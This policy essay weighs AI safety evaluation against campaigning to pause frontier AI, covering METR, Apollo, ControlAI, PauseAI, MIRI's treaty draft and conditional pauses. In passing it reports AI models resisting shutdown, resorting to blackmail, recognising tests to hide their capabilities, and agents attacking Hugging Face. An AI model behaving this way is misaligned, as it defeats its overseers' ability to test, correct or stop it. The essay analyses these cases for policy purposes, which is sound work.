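His own rule, "stop unless shown safe", also has a problem. *Shifting the burden of proof* admitted that nobody yet knew concretely what evidence would prove a model safe, and evaluators still can't certify safety. If companies had to wait for proof, the rule would amount to a pause of unknown length. Campaigners would welcome that, but someone who opposes a pause would have to accept weaker evidence, as the FDA does when it asks for good trials rather than certainty.

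How much weaker depends on the stakes. If a catastrophe would be a thousand times worse than the delay needed to avoid it, a regulator weighing the two would want the chance of catastrophe to be below one in a thousand. No existing test can show that the chance is that low.

Waiting also has drawbacks. One reader on the forum LessWrong, where the essay appeared as *Reframing the burden of proof*, agreed that companies should bear the burden but thought the FDA was a poor model, because it had kept some safe and highly effective medicines off the market. The reader preferred aviation as a model. Americans argued for two decades about whether the 1962 law had slowed their access to new drugs.

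Both rules require people who can judge the evidence. Under the stricter rule, someone would have to review AI companies' evidence of safety, as Kelsey did with drug companies'. The burden-of-proof argument is therefore more an objection to the present law than to the evaluator's job. But Kelsey could keep a drug off the market by refusing to approve it, and someone who joins METR or Apollo today has no such power.

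### Are the evaluators independent?

METR, Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute all stress the value of outside or independent testing. Alfour replies that the companies decide who may test an unreleased model, when, and under what confidentiality terms. Barnes herself has said that METR's early work was not meaningful oversight, partly because its agreements gave it no formal permission to raise the alarm. People inside evaluation organisations told Alfour that they could not publicly criticise the companies without losing access to their models. Outsiders cannot check these anonymous accounts, but the incentive they describe is real, and even a reader who rejected most of Alfour's essay thought this criticism much better than his points about personal connections.

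Those points concern people who move between evaluators and companies, as Barnes did. Two of Apollo's co-founders left for Goodfire, a start-up that studies the inner workings of AI models and says it wants to design the next generation of them. The UK institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI before joining the US government's AI Safety Institute, as a guest on a Lawfare podcast noted. Alfour adds that Christiano had once shared a house with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, later joined Anthropic.

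The usual defence is that few people understand frontier AI and most of them have worked at an AI company. Financial regulators recruit from Wall Street for the same reason. One reader objected that nine years had passed since Christiano and Amodei shared a house, and that anyone who thinks this affected Christiano's work should name a decision it changed. Alfour accepted that personal ties don't prove bias, but he thought they made shared opinions more likely, and that outsiders have to rely on such clues because so much happens in private. He would like evaluators to have different friends, professional culture and career prospects from the people they assess.

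In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Rob Reich, who worked at the US institute, describes small safety organisations clustered near San Francisco with ties to Open Philanthropy or to the rationalist and effective altruist communities. Not everyone who leaves an evaluation organisation goes to an AI company. According to Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, David Krueger spent six months helping to set up the UK institute, left in early 2024, and now argues that extinction is more likely than not unless governments change course. Alfour's list and Krueger's example are individual cases, and a count of where departing evaluators go would be better evidence.

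California's new law addresses the risk that staff movement will corrupt auditors. An auditor may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for the same matter at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Barnes, who left OpenAI long ago, would pass. But the rule covers only past work, so it would not catch an evaluator who goes easy on a company in the hope of working there next year. Alfour worries about this kind of pressure when he mentions career prospects.

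Shared backgrounds could also lead evaluators and companies to make the same mistakes. For example, Redwood Research reports that METR broadly agrees with the companies, though with more doubt, that current assessments of frontier models are reliable. Redwood's author thinks the assessments are weaker than the companies say, so METR and the companies might be making the same mistake. But Redwood belongs to much the same professional circle as METR and has investigated an incident jointly with it, so people in that circle evidently can disagree. METR's report on Anthropic's speed-up is also hard to read as a favour to the company.

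Mandatory audits could make evaluators more dependent on AI companies. METR takes no money from these companies, but an auditor under the Illinois law is hired by the company it audits and can lose the contract. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that this arrangement creates a conflict of interest. It favours requiring companies to buy liability insurance instead, so that an insurer loses its own money if it underestimates the risk. Apollo's product arm could also count as a financial conflict under the Illinois law.

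The FDA's example suggests that industry funding need not make a reviewer unreliable. Drug companies have paid fees that support the agency's reviews since 1992, but the agency can still refuse a drug. AI evaluators depend on companies for access and have no power to block a model's release. The defence that ex-colleagues can be fair therefore doesn't answer this part of Alfour's charge.

### What the companies gain

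Alfour argues that companies cooperate because charities and taxpayers pay for the testing, and the companies look better while giving up almost nothing. METR and Apollo have listed companies as partners on their websites. Alfour concludes that evaluators are in practice helping with public relations. Campaigners call this safetywashing, which means presenting work as a contribution to safety when its main effect is to improve a company's image or products.

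Defenders can reply that a company has easier ways to gain goodwill, such as sponsoring a conference or publishing a list of principles, which wouldn't give outsiders a chance to discover that its model deceives people. Image is therefore probably not its only motive for allowing evaluations. But the approval of people known to worry about AI is worth more to a company than the goodwill from sponsoring a conference, because it is harder to get. Besides improving a company's image, an audit may help it in court in California.

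OpenAI endorsed the Illinois audit law and called it one of the strongest in the country. On the day the Illinois House passed the bill, OpenAI also published a voluntary framework designed to match the laws of the three states, according to Mondaq. The company may have done this because it welcomed supervision, or because it preferred an audit to a law that could stop it.

Evaluations could also lead companies to take more risks. Economists call this risk compensation: people take more risks once they feel safer, as when drivers of safer cars drive faster. A company that trusts its evaluators to catch serious problems might train or release a more capable model than it otherwise would. That would be a downside of evaluation work even if nobody outside the company heard of the evaluation.

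The claim that evaluations lend AI companies legitimacy depends on whether lawmakers and the public worry less when they learn that outsiders are testing the models. Alfour's only evidence is his experience of talking to them. The best-documented reaction to an evaluation so far was the alarm that followed METR's report on Anthropic, though it was mostly among people who were already worried. Evaluators probably reassure people when they find little and alarm them when they find a lot, so the claim is most convincing for the years before 2026, when the findings were milder.

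### Silence about extinction

Alfour also objects to what evaluators leave out. He searched the three organisations' websites for the word "extinction" and found no results for the UK institute, two for METR and one for Apollo. He says people take this silence as neutral confirmation that the situation isn't urgent. A politician might reason that the experts who test these models would say so if they were afraid of them.

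Searching for one word is a crude test. METR writes about catastrophe and loss of control, and Barnes, in *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, says that her team starts from the most plausible way a system could cause an existential risk and then asks "Why might we be wrong about thinking it was safe?" She was just as frank in her 80,000 Hours interview. So the people who run evaluations have hardly hidden their fears. But an MP is more likely to read an institute's summary than a long interview with Barnes, and "loss of control" sounds much less final than "extinction". Staff at a government institute are in an even harder position, since they can hardly campaign against their own ministers' policy.

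Alfour and his Conjecture co-founder, Leahy, had made a harsher version of this complaint three years earlier. In *Lying is cowardice, not strategy* (2023), they wrote that hiding your beliefs in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever your motives. They believed that many people in AI safety privately wanted all progress towards human-level AI to stop but publicly praised responsible scaling policies. As a result, they said, people kept telling them that hardly anyone in the field wanted to stop. METR's predecessor had called the policies a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Amodei had used the policies to portray a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position.

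The most popular reply compared this with the minimum wage. A campaigner who wants $20 an hour can honestly argue for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as they don't deny wanting $20. Another reader doubted that the people under attack thought a pause was the better policy. The reader roughly estimated the chance of catastrophe at 35% on the current course, 25% if the US president ordered a pause in 2024, 5% if a good regulator enforced something like responsible scaling policies, and 3% with a worldwide halt of ten years or more. Someone with those beliefs could support responsible scaling policies without hiding anything.

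That defends their honesty better than it defends the strategy, because the 5% depended on a regulator with real powers, and companies kept writing their own policies. Another participant predicted that without objective tests binding everyone, a company would always find a reason to continue, such as that stopping alone would achieve nothing.

Leahy and Gabe considered Christiano's silence the most conspicuous. By 2026 he was publicly calling for a pause while sitting on OpenAI's board. His case suggests that people who work closely with the companies may still speak out eventually, though three years is a long delay if the campaigners are right about the danger.

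Frank reporting can mislead people too. Someone who thought Alfour had overstated his case made another argument against evaluations. If evaluators tell a newcomer that a model can't yet cause a certain catastrophe, the newcomer may become too relaxed about the next model, even if the statement is true. But evaluators who published only alarming results would soon lose people's trust. A better remedy is to say in the same report how soon the result might change, which METR at least tries to do with its time horizons.

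### Does evaluation crowd out advocacy?

Alfour's most practical complaint is that evaluations have drawn money and people away from informing lawmakers. He believes the public is hearing about the risk of extinction ten years too late as a result. When he raised funds for ControlAI, donors repeatedly asked why they shouldn't support one of the less controversial projects instead. *What's the deal with evals*, a short post sceptical of the field, also says that funders "seem particularly enchanted with evals".

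These accounts show that donors like evaluations, but they don't show that those donors would otherwise have funded campaigns. A donor who finds campaigns too controversial might have given to laboratory research or another cause instead. Some of the money could never have gone to campaigns, because the British government would not have spent the institute's budget on campaigns that lobby it.

Campaigners have also used evaluators' work. A critic of *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community* looked up five of the MPs who had signed ControlAI's statement and found that one, Ben Lake, had given a speech on the dangers of superintelligence, in which he talked at length about Apollo's experiments. Alfour says that ControlAI now rarely cites evaluation organisations and prefers a report by the nonprofit Palisade Research on models that resist shutdown, or Anthropic's finding that models resorted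 to blackmail. Both came from tests of how models behave. He therefore objects much less to testing itself than to organisations that test models in partnership with the companies and draw no political conclusion.

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US doubts that test results can persuade anyone in power. Reacting to a new benchmark, she wrote that no scientific result would replace advocacy. She thinks lawmakers know too little about frontier AI, and have too few precedents for its risks, for a finding alone to shock them into acting, as people once hoped. In her view, it has to come with a recommendation, a policy and a means of enforcement. Jim Babcock, another participant in the discussion, answered that evaluations also help experts understand what is happening, and the reaction to METR's report on Anthropic later supported his point.

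Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in 2024 that tests of whether AI can automate AI research alarm only people who already accept the argument about runaway progress, unlike tests of hacking or deception, which measure things most people already fear. He expected new models, demonstrations and accidents to drive more action than evaluations. He still supported funding talented evaluators, but wanted them to know what response a result should trigger before they designed the test.

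The history of thalidomide supports much of what Elmore says. Senator Estes Kefauver had been calling for stricter drug laws for two years, and few people in Congress had listened. Then the *Washington Post* reported that Kelsey had kept the drug off the American market, and legislators took up his bill. Clarke doubts that anyone would have proposed the final law without her persistence. But her review changed the law only after the drug had severely harmed children abroad, a newspaper had publicised her work and a senator had spent years campaigning for stricter rules.

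## The case for campaigning to stop or slow AI development

If PauseAI is right, campaigners against advanced AI are in much the same position as Kefauver was before the thalidomide story broke. Some lawmakers have already heard convincing arguments, but no group of voters would reward them for acting. This case for campaigning holds even if every evaluation is honest and useful, because somebody would still have to give politicians an incentive to restrict a fast-growing industry.

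### Why lawmakers who agree may not act

PauseAI describes an imaginary member of the European Parliament (MEP) who receives an excellent briefing on AI risk and more or less believes it. To act on it, she would have to spend political capital, fight an industry that her government is courting for investment, and act before colleagues who would rather wait. Her constituents write to her about other things, so she does nothing. PauseAI gives a real example from its Brussels conference in February 2026, where it says the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with its position but said she needed more public support.

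One MEP is weak evidence, and asking for more public support may have been a polite way to turn down the request. But politicians plausibly do have an incentive to wait for that support. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, used to work in quantitative finance, where fund managers who lost money kept their clients if everyone else had lost money too, but went broke if they had lost it alone. A politician who warns of extinction when few colleagues do takes a similar risk by standing alone. A large and visible movement would make the warning safer to give. PauseAI therefore doesn't mind if its supporters write clumsy letters. Experts can make the argument, while the letters show that voters care enough to write and may remember the issue at the next election.

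*Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, 2026), a paper from ControlAI, argues instead that lawmakers do so little mainly because they haven't heard about the risk of extinction from artificial superintelligence (ASI). ControlAI's staff had met lawmakers more than 300 times, and in most of those meetings they were the first to explain this risk. About half of the British lawmakers they briefed went on to support ControlAI's campaign.

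Those lawmakers took a public position without waiting for voters to demand it, which seems to count against PauseAI. However, the British statement asks only for regulation that the government had already promised, so lawmakers gave up little by signing it. A ban would require governments to give up economic and military advantages, and Miotti and colleagues accept that they will do this only under pressure from many parts of society. Briefing lawmakers may therefore be enough to get them to sign a statement, but a ban probably also requires pressure from voters.

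Governments sometimes act without a public movement behind them. PauseAI acknowledges that countries agreed on a moratorium on human cloning without one. In a discussion of its strategy that addressed a one-off US executive ban on Fable, an Anthropic model, PauseAI also conceded that it would be too strong to say policymakers never act without organised voters. But a new president can overturn a predecessor's executive ban overnight, and PauseAI wants a limit that survives a change of government.

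### Briefing every lawmaker

ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* proposes that countries ban the deliberate development of superintelligence and prohibit some of the capabilities that lead to it, such as automated AI research and hacking. Countries would also license advanced AI development and require companies to show, before running an AI, that it will not use prohibited capabilities. Individual countries would pass these measures first and then build support for a treaty.

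ControlAI runs the second part of the plan, the briefings, like a sales operation. It first counted signatures, and later also began counting speeches, articles and interviews in which a lawmaker it had briefed mentioned extinction risk or preventing superintelligence. A speech about job losses doesn't count. For lawmakers who want to go further, ControlAI has drafted a full bill with parliamentary lawyers, which it presented to the prime minister's office and invites MPs to introduce.

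This method doesn't depend on rare talent or connections. Miotti and colleagues think a new graduate can work out how to raise one of these numbers. In Canada, a single employee with no policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year. But the number of supporters can rise without making a ban more likely, and none of ControlAI's numbers measures how lawmakers would vote when their vote could hurt them.

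Miotti and colleagues put the chance of achieving an international ban at about 10% with a budget of $50 million a year, and about 30% with $500 million. They admit that these figures are mostly gut feeling, but they list six things that would have to go right:

- ControlAI keeps a good internal culture while growing extremely fast.
- Its estimates, such as how many people an advertising budget reaches, hold up.
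- The approach works at the larger scale and donors keep paying for it.
- The issue becomes one of the ten most prominent in the United States and two or three other major countries.
- Governments understand the danger well enough to avoid ineffective measures.
- The major powers join the ban, or the countries behind it are strong enough to deter the rest.

If these conditions were independent and equally likely, each would need a 68% chance of being met for the combined chance to reach 10%. At 50% each, the combined chance would be less than 2%. The conditions probably aren't independent, since a campaign that made extinction a top political issue would find it easier to raise money. Even so, several of them are hard to meet, and 10% looks optimistic.

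### Letters, marches and pressure on companies

ControlAI also wants to reach the public. With $50 million a year, it would spend about $16 million on advertisements and try to increase its mailing list from 180,000 people to two million. About 2% of subscribers currently contact their lawmakers when asked. At that rate, one appeal to two million people would produce 40,000 messages. If all the subscribers were American and evenly spread, each office in the US House of Representatives would get about 90, enough to notice. If the response rate fell tenfold as the list grew, each office would get nine.

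PauseAI uses marches to show how many people care and how serious they are, and the marches also help it recruit. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, an account by a MIRI staff member of a PauseAI US conference in Washington, describes a protest at the Capitol that attracted little attention from outsiders but strengthened the participants' sense of belonging to a movement. The conference also trained volunteers to lobby and arranged meetings with congressional staff for at least 60 people. PauseAI UK also trains organisers, and it wrote a memo to all MPs before a parliamentary debate it had proposed on AI safety.

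Campaigning relies on friendships as much as on arguments. PauseAI cites the sociologist Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in Mississippi in 1964. The people who took part had more ties to other participants and more experience of organising than those who withdrew, and strength of conviction was not the main difference between the two groups. PauseAI therefore wants organisers to train the next organisers. It expects an accident or another shock to make a pause possible for a brief period, and a movement that began recruiting only then would be too late.

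A mass movement also has to stay focused on its demand, which is hard because people dislike AI for many reasons. At the Washington conference, an organiser described passers-by who saw "AI" on a petition table, asked whether the petition was for or against, and signed at once when they heard it was against. A director of PauseAI's Australian branch estimated that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints. Miotti and colleagues think such support can do harm, because people who vaguely dislike AI will settle for weak laws. They point to environmental campaigners who opposed nuclear power even though it would have helped with climate change.

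One participant in the discussion of PauseAI's strategy passed on a more specific fear, that AI companies might exploit public anger to get rules that stop everyone else's research but exempt their own as "safety research". A possible precedent is the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the US government created in the 19th century to restrain the railways, but which the railways arguably ended up using to suppress competition. PauseAI's defences include a charter for its branches, a brand licence that it can revoke and a single clear demand. These should help keep its own branches in line, but they give it little control over how politicians use the anger.

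Campaigners also pressure the companies' staff and customers. MIRI points out that relatively few researchers can advance frontier AI, so resignations could hurt a company. But researchers who resign over safety are likely to be the most cautious, and many of their colleagues see no danger and would carry on. Resignations would need to be numerous, or public enough to alarm lawmakers, to do much more than slow one company. Holly Elmore tells people who join AI companies that they are doing wrong, and some potential allies say her manner drives them away.

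A boycott has a similar problem, because a customer who cancels ChatGPT and subscribes to a rival's chatbot only moves money from one frontier AI company to another. The boycott could slow development if it spread to all of these companies or pushed them to support a limit that bound them all.

### MIRI's plan for an international halt

One country can't stop the development of superintelligence alone, which is a problem for every route discussed so far. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft agreement, written for MIRI, that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join.

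Software is hard to police, so the agreement relies mainly on controlling chips. Most AI chips come from a short supply chain. Nvidia designs them, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and TSMC's most advanced machines come from a single Dutch firm, ASML. Under the agreement, inspectors would track new chips from the factory. Countries would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost very roughly $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives these limits, measured in computing operations:

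| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 10^22 operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10^23 | Prohibited |
| Any training above 10^24 | Prohibited |

The agreement would prohibit training new models with 10^24 operations or more, which is less than a tenth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. People could keep using current AI that is safe. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them would have to run continuously for about two years to reach the limit. A small hidden cluster would therefore be of little use to someone trying to cheat.

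Because researchers could find ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, the agreement would also restrict research, including work on more efficient AI chips and on training methods that would greatly increase a general-purpose model's abilities. Citizens of member countries could not fund, teach or publish banned research anywhere in the world. Inspectors could interview researchers, and auditors could work inside selected organisations. If sanctions and other measures failed, members could use targeted cyberattacks or military force against a facility that was developing superintelligence.

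In the July 2026 version, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but warn that advances in AI could weaken it. METR's findings on Anthropic's speed-up make this warning more serious, because faster research shortens the time for which counting chips will work. Faster research also makes a halt more urgent.

MIRI does not expect the two governments to sign such a text without preparatory steps. It suggests that they first promise each other not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then track chips at home, notify each other of major training runs and test verification methods together. Some people would make only preparations like these for now, and halt development later if necessary. The notes to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, reject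 that approach on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late.

### Would a pause backfire?

In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would increase the risk of catastrophe. She said it would deprive alignment researchers of capable models to study, cause a sudden jump in AI's abilities when it ended, and push AI development underground or into less careful countries.

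Belrose objected to a pause because she thought alignment advanced through trial and error on real models. Before 2020, she wrote, researchers had nothing like a general AI to study, and the theory they produced was of little use. When she made this argument, a pause would have limited researchers to GPT-4 or weaker models. Her objection is weaker now because they have far more capable models, which they could keep studying during a pause. MIRI's proposed agreement would also allow some specialised training runs for safety research.

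Belrose's view also depended on optimism about alignment. She found it hard to imagine GPT-4 being much more aligned than it was, and thought that researchers could correct later models step by step. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in 2026 counts against that optimism, although Belrose could answer that nobody would have learned about this kind of failure without the agents. But trial and error works only when researchers can see the errors, and models have become better at recognising tests.

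The sudden jump could come from hardware that improved while training was paused. Belrose assumed that the computing power a given sum buys would keep doubling every two and a half years. Developers could then buy 16 times as much computing power for the same money after a ten-year pause, and 256 times as much after 20 years. On the same assumption, the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023 would have added only about 15%, although companies could also have stockpiled chips. MIRI's agreement would reduce the jump by restricting chip production and research, which most of the proposals Belrose was criticising did not restrict.

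Her argument is stronger against a badly designed pause. *We're not ready*, a 2023 essay, accepts that training models even slightly larger than the best of the time added to the danger. But it warns that campaigners who ask for a full pause might get a partial one, such as a temporary ban on large training runs that leaves companies free to improve their algorithms. When the ban ended, progress could be much faster than if nobody had paused, and the public might think the campaigners had raised a false alarm. The events of 2026 have made this more worrying. METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to the company's use of its own AI in research, and a ban on large training runs alone would let much of that research continue.

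MIRI argues that AI work wouldn't move abroad under its proposed agreement, because countries outside it couldn't get enough chips. Members would offer these countries access to supervised computing power if they joined, and impose trade restrictions if they didn't. MIRI compares this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and cites the sanctions on North Korea, but North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. The world has survived that, but MIRI believes that a single misaligned superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone, so by MIRI's own reasoning the agreement would have to work better than the nuclear treaty did. Advanced chips may be harder to make than nuclear weapons, which helps, but MIRI concedes that the task gets harder with every year of delay.

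Belrose also opposed a global pause even if it succeeded. She put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at 1–2%, and the chance that a successful pause would lead to tyranny at 30–40%, because she expected enforcement to require something like a world government. Anyone who shares those estimates should oppose a pause. But someone could reasonably support one if they put the risk from AI above 10%, as Hubinger does, and think an ordinary arms treaty would be enough to enforce it.

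MIRI's draft treaty partly addresses the fear of tyranny by giving the United States and China a veto each and letting any country leave with a year's notice. But it would still give governments a great deal of power, because it bans some research worldwide and permits military strikes.

A pause might also never end. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), by Matthew Barnett, compares earlier moratoria. Scientists imposed a moratorium on recombinant DNA research in 1974 and soon lifted it, but nobody knows whether countries will ever lift their bans on human cloning. The risk of an endless pause matters most to people who expect great benefits from superintelligence. Amadori, one of ControlAI's writers, concedes that a ban would not solve the problem indefinitely but values the extra decades it would provide. Miotti, ControlAI's founder, doesn't know whether people should eventually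 build superintelligence under better institutions, but thinks any plan to build it safely requires a ban first.

### Is a ban politically out of reach?

During the debate in 2023, a sceptic offered to bet up to $1,000 that nobody could name a powerful, profitable or militarily useful technology that the world had effectively banned in the previous 150 years. An opponent suggested human cloning and CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Neither is a close match, because industry could replace CFCs at a higher cost, and a country that gives up cloning doesn't fall behind its rivals militarily.

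In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had safety rules in place (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, 2026). The bill would also direct the government to seek international agreements. It shows that a prominent politician is willing to propose a ban, which sceptics had doubted.

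The bill could be hard to pass, and its definition of "superintelligence" could also cause trouble. According to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, the term includes any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is a much lower bar than the usual meaning of the word, and companies could argue that the bill would ban products that people already use. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, wrote in July that the political will for an agreement did not yet exist. MIRI replies that political will for a policy is often lacking until an alarming accident or a surge of public support suddenly creates it.

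An American law to stop or slow AI development would not bind China. A MIRI memo, updated in October 2026, lists Chinese statements since 2017 that show a willingness to engage on global AI governance. These statements weaken the claim that China would refuse to talk, but they don't show that it would stop developing AI. PauseAI itself mentions reports of a Chinese plan to spend $295 billion on data centres.

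The companies are also spending heavily to prevent regulation. Miotti cites figures of nearly $130 million for AI-related lobbying in Washington in 2025, and more than $125 million raised by a political fund that opposes candidates who favour regulating AI. He and his co-authors nevertheless think that $50 million a year gives them a chance, because almost nobody wants to die and both parties can therefore agree. In the discussion of ControlAI's *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, a critic objected that the plan assumes the race results from a misunderstanding, when it may result from conflicting interests. Briefings can change the minds of misinformed politicians, but they won't stop powerful people who understand the risk and expect to gain from taking it. The growth in lobbying supports the critic, though much of that money may come from people who don't believe in the danger.

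Many campaigners expect to fail. ControlAI gives itself about a 30% chance even with ten times the $50 million budget. The Australian director of PauseAI initially had a gut feeling that the chance of countries agreeing a treaty was about 15%, and his estimate has since risen but is still well below 50%. The case for joining a campaign therefore rests partly on how bad extinction would be and partly on what a campaign could achieve without winning a ban. PauseAI thinks organised voters would help any serious safety law to pass. That is probably true of licensing or compulsory audits, but less clear for a partial pause, which could leave the world worse off if the fears in *We're not ready* are right.

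### Should a pause campaign support technical safety work?

Many safety researchers see no reason to switch to campaigning, because they think their work reduces the danger whether or not development slows. In one discussion, one of them pointed out that catastrophe isn't certain without a slowdown, so technical work can still help. Another participant put the chance of catastrophe in that case at 95–97%. If it is that high, safety research has little chance of succeeding unless a slowdown gives it more time.

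Forecasts that advanced AI will arrive sooner have sharpened this disagreement, because slow research programmes now depend more on governments stopping the companies for long enough to finish the research. The same forecasts strengthen the case for technical work that companies can use within months, such as better monitoring.

People who support a pause also disagree about technical safety work. At its Washington conference, PauseAI US told volunteers that it does not work with the AI companies but does "cautiously support some technical safety work." In the comments on *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, a critic called this position "insane". The critic argued that researchers cannot bring about a pause by avoiding alignment work in case it speeds up AI, because only an international agreement can do that. Meanwhile, the critic said, the many developers who see no danger will carry on, so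 somebody has to work out how to make their systems safe.

The essay's author, who supports many kinds of alignment research, defended some of the caution. Some work labelled "safety" mainly makes models more capable, and some depends so heavily on the companies for models and computing power that the companies can influence it. The author thought that research into automating AI research was clearly unjustified, but that studying a model's inner workings was probably worth the risk of helping someone train a better model. A third participant thought alignment research was so far behind that even much more money would not solve the problem in time.

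Elmore expects meaningful technical safety work only after a pause, when regulators outside the companies have real power. MIRI's agreement would support such work by paying former AI developers to do safer research, partly to make it harder for countries outside the agreement to hire them.

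## The case that evaluation and campaigning need each other

Elmore wants a regulator with the power to stop AI development, and that regulator would need to know when to use it. A third position therefore treats evaluation and campaigning as a division of labour. Evaluators find out how dangerous a model is, and campaigners create the political pressure to act on the findings. The conditional pause is the plan that most obviously depends on both.

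### How a conditional pause would work

A conditional pause needs a threshold, a test, a duty to stop and a condition for resuming. One contributor to the 2023 debate gave an example based on METR's early work. A company would have to stop once its model could do 80% of the subtasks involved in copying itself to other servers, with 80% reliability. It could continue only after showing that the risks from this ability would not arise.

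*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) turns the idea into a proposed treaty that would have to include the United States and China.

| Part | What the treaty proposes | Who would have to supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Testing begins above a set amount of training computation | Government AI safety institutes, which would also revise it |
| Test | Audits during development, with access to the model's inner workings | Evaluators at the institutes or other public bodies |
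| Duty to stop | Countries halt a model that poses an unacceptable risk | Lawmakers, who may need pressure from voters |
| Condition for resuming | The institutes are convinced that the risk is acceptable | Safety researchers and evaluators |

Scholefield and her co-authors recognise that countries may not sign until the public and policymakers see the risk differently. Evaluators can contribute evidence to that change, but campaigners work on it full time.

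Campaigners need evaluators as well. Scholefield and colleagues report that PauseAI's proposal uses evaluation results to decide whether a model may go ahead. They also found that proposals for international agreements set the computing threshold anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. The highest figure is 10,000 times the lowest, so someone with technical knowledge still has to work out where the danger begins.

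Even a complete halt needs rules for ending it, unless its supporters want it to be permanent. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that specified conditions for ending the whole treaty. He recommends a five-year limit on AI development, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. One possible condition is that skilled testers fail to make a capable model produce harmful output. In an experiment Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to anyone, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Governments that had relied on the private test would have lifted the limit too early.

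*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that during a halt somebody would have to decide which AI systems are safe enough to keep running. A successful campaign would therefore create more work for evaluators.

### "Pauses done right"

Evan Hubinger argued in 2023 that responsible scaling policies are "pauses done right". He had spent three years at MIRI before joining Anthropic, where he helped draft the company's policy. He reasoned that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some idea of what should end it. They could ask companies and governments to write that condition into a policy, which is a much clearer request than "pause".

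The best-known request at the time, the six-month pause in the Future of Life Institute's letter, was hard to defend. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, the organisers of the 2023 debate could find nobody to argue for it, although many of the participants had signed the letter. When Hubinger made the same complaint, a reader offered to defend the pause, pointing out that the letter's wording was "at least" six months.

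Hubinger also thought his approach was easier to achieve, because companies give up future profits more readily than present ones and so might accept strict rules for models they had not yet built. Once most of an industry had accepted a standard voluntarily, governments could impose it on the rest. He praised campaigners for building public support and said that responsible scaling policies could "live or die" by it. But he wanted them to campaign for specific measures, such as outside auditors and laws making the policies compulsory.

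Hubinger acknowledged a gap in his plan. He believed that careful testers could establish what a model was able to do, but they could not yet tell whether a model capable of seizing power would try. He hoped that researchers would learn to examine a model's inner workings well enough to rule out hidden deception, and that governments would then require companies to pass a test of this understanding. If the research failed, the companies would have to stop.

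Critics worried that policymakers would not notice the gap. One thought a policy that only looked adequate to governments would be much worse than one that was clearly inadequate. A company might pass every test anyone had thought of and still miss the problem that mattered. Hubinger replied that every plan for making AI go well assumed a solution to some unsolved problem, and that his critics should describe a better plan.

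That is a fair demand of someone who thinks AI development will continue anyway, but a less convincing answer to people who want to stop it until the problem is solved. Hubinger's plan would also stop development at that point, but only if the companies or governments kept to it, and a company can rewrite a voluntary policy. In September 2026, a departing Anthropic researcher accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly, and Hubinger publicly called him "correct", as The Business Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* reports.

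### Does the plan have too many steps?

Another reader in 2023 called the evaluation route "strongly inferior" to a pause because so many things had to go right together. Suppose that a conditional pause depends on four steps: a test detects the danger, the company runs it in time, the result forces a real stop, and the stop lasts until the safeguards are adequate. If each step has a 70% chance of success and the steps are independent, the chance that all four succeed is

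0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24

or about 24%. For the whole plan to have a 70% chance, each step would need about 91%.

The steps may not be independent, though. A government determined enough to pass a strict law would probably also pay for good tests and resist pressure to let companies resume early. If detecting the danger had a 70% chance of success and each later step had a 90% chance once the earlier ones had succeeded, the chance of every step succeeding would be about 51%.

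Steps can also fail together. A model able to do serious harm is more likely to recognise a test and hide what it can do, so tests may be least reliable for the most dangerous models. A company in a close race also has the strongest reason to weaken its threshold just as its models approach it.

An immediate pause doesn't depend on detecting danger first. Scher and colleagues favour conservative limits for this reason, since nobody knows where the catastrophic threshold lies. But a pause would need four other steps to succeed. The United States and China would have to agree before anyone had proof of danger, inspectors would have to catch cheats even as training methods improved, governments would have to hold firm for years, and researchers would have to use the time to make AI safe. If each step has a 70% chance of success, the chance that all four succeed is also 24%.

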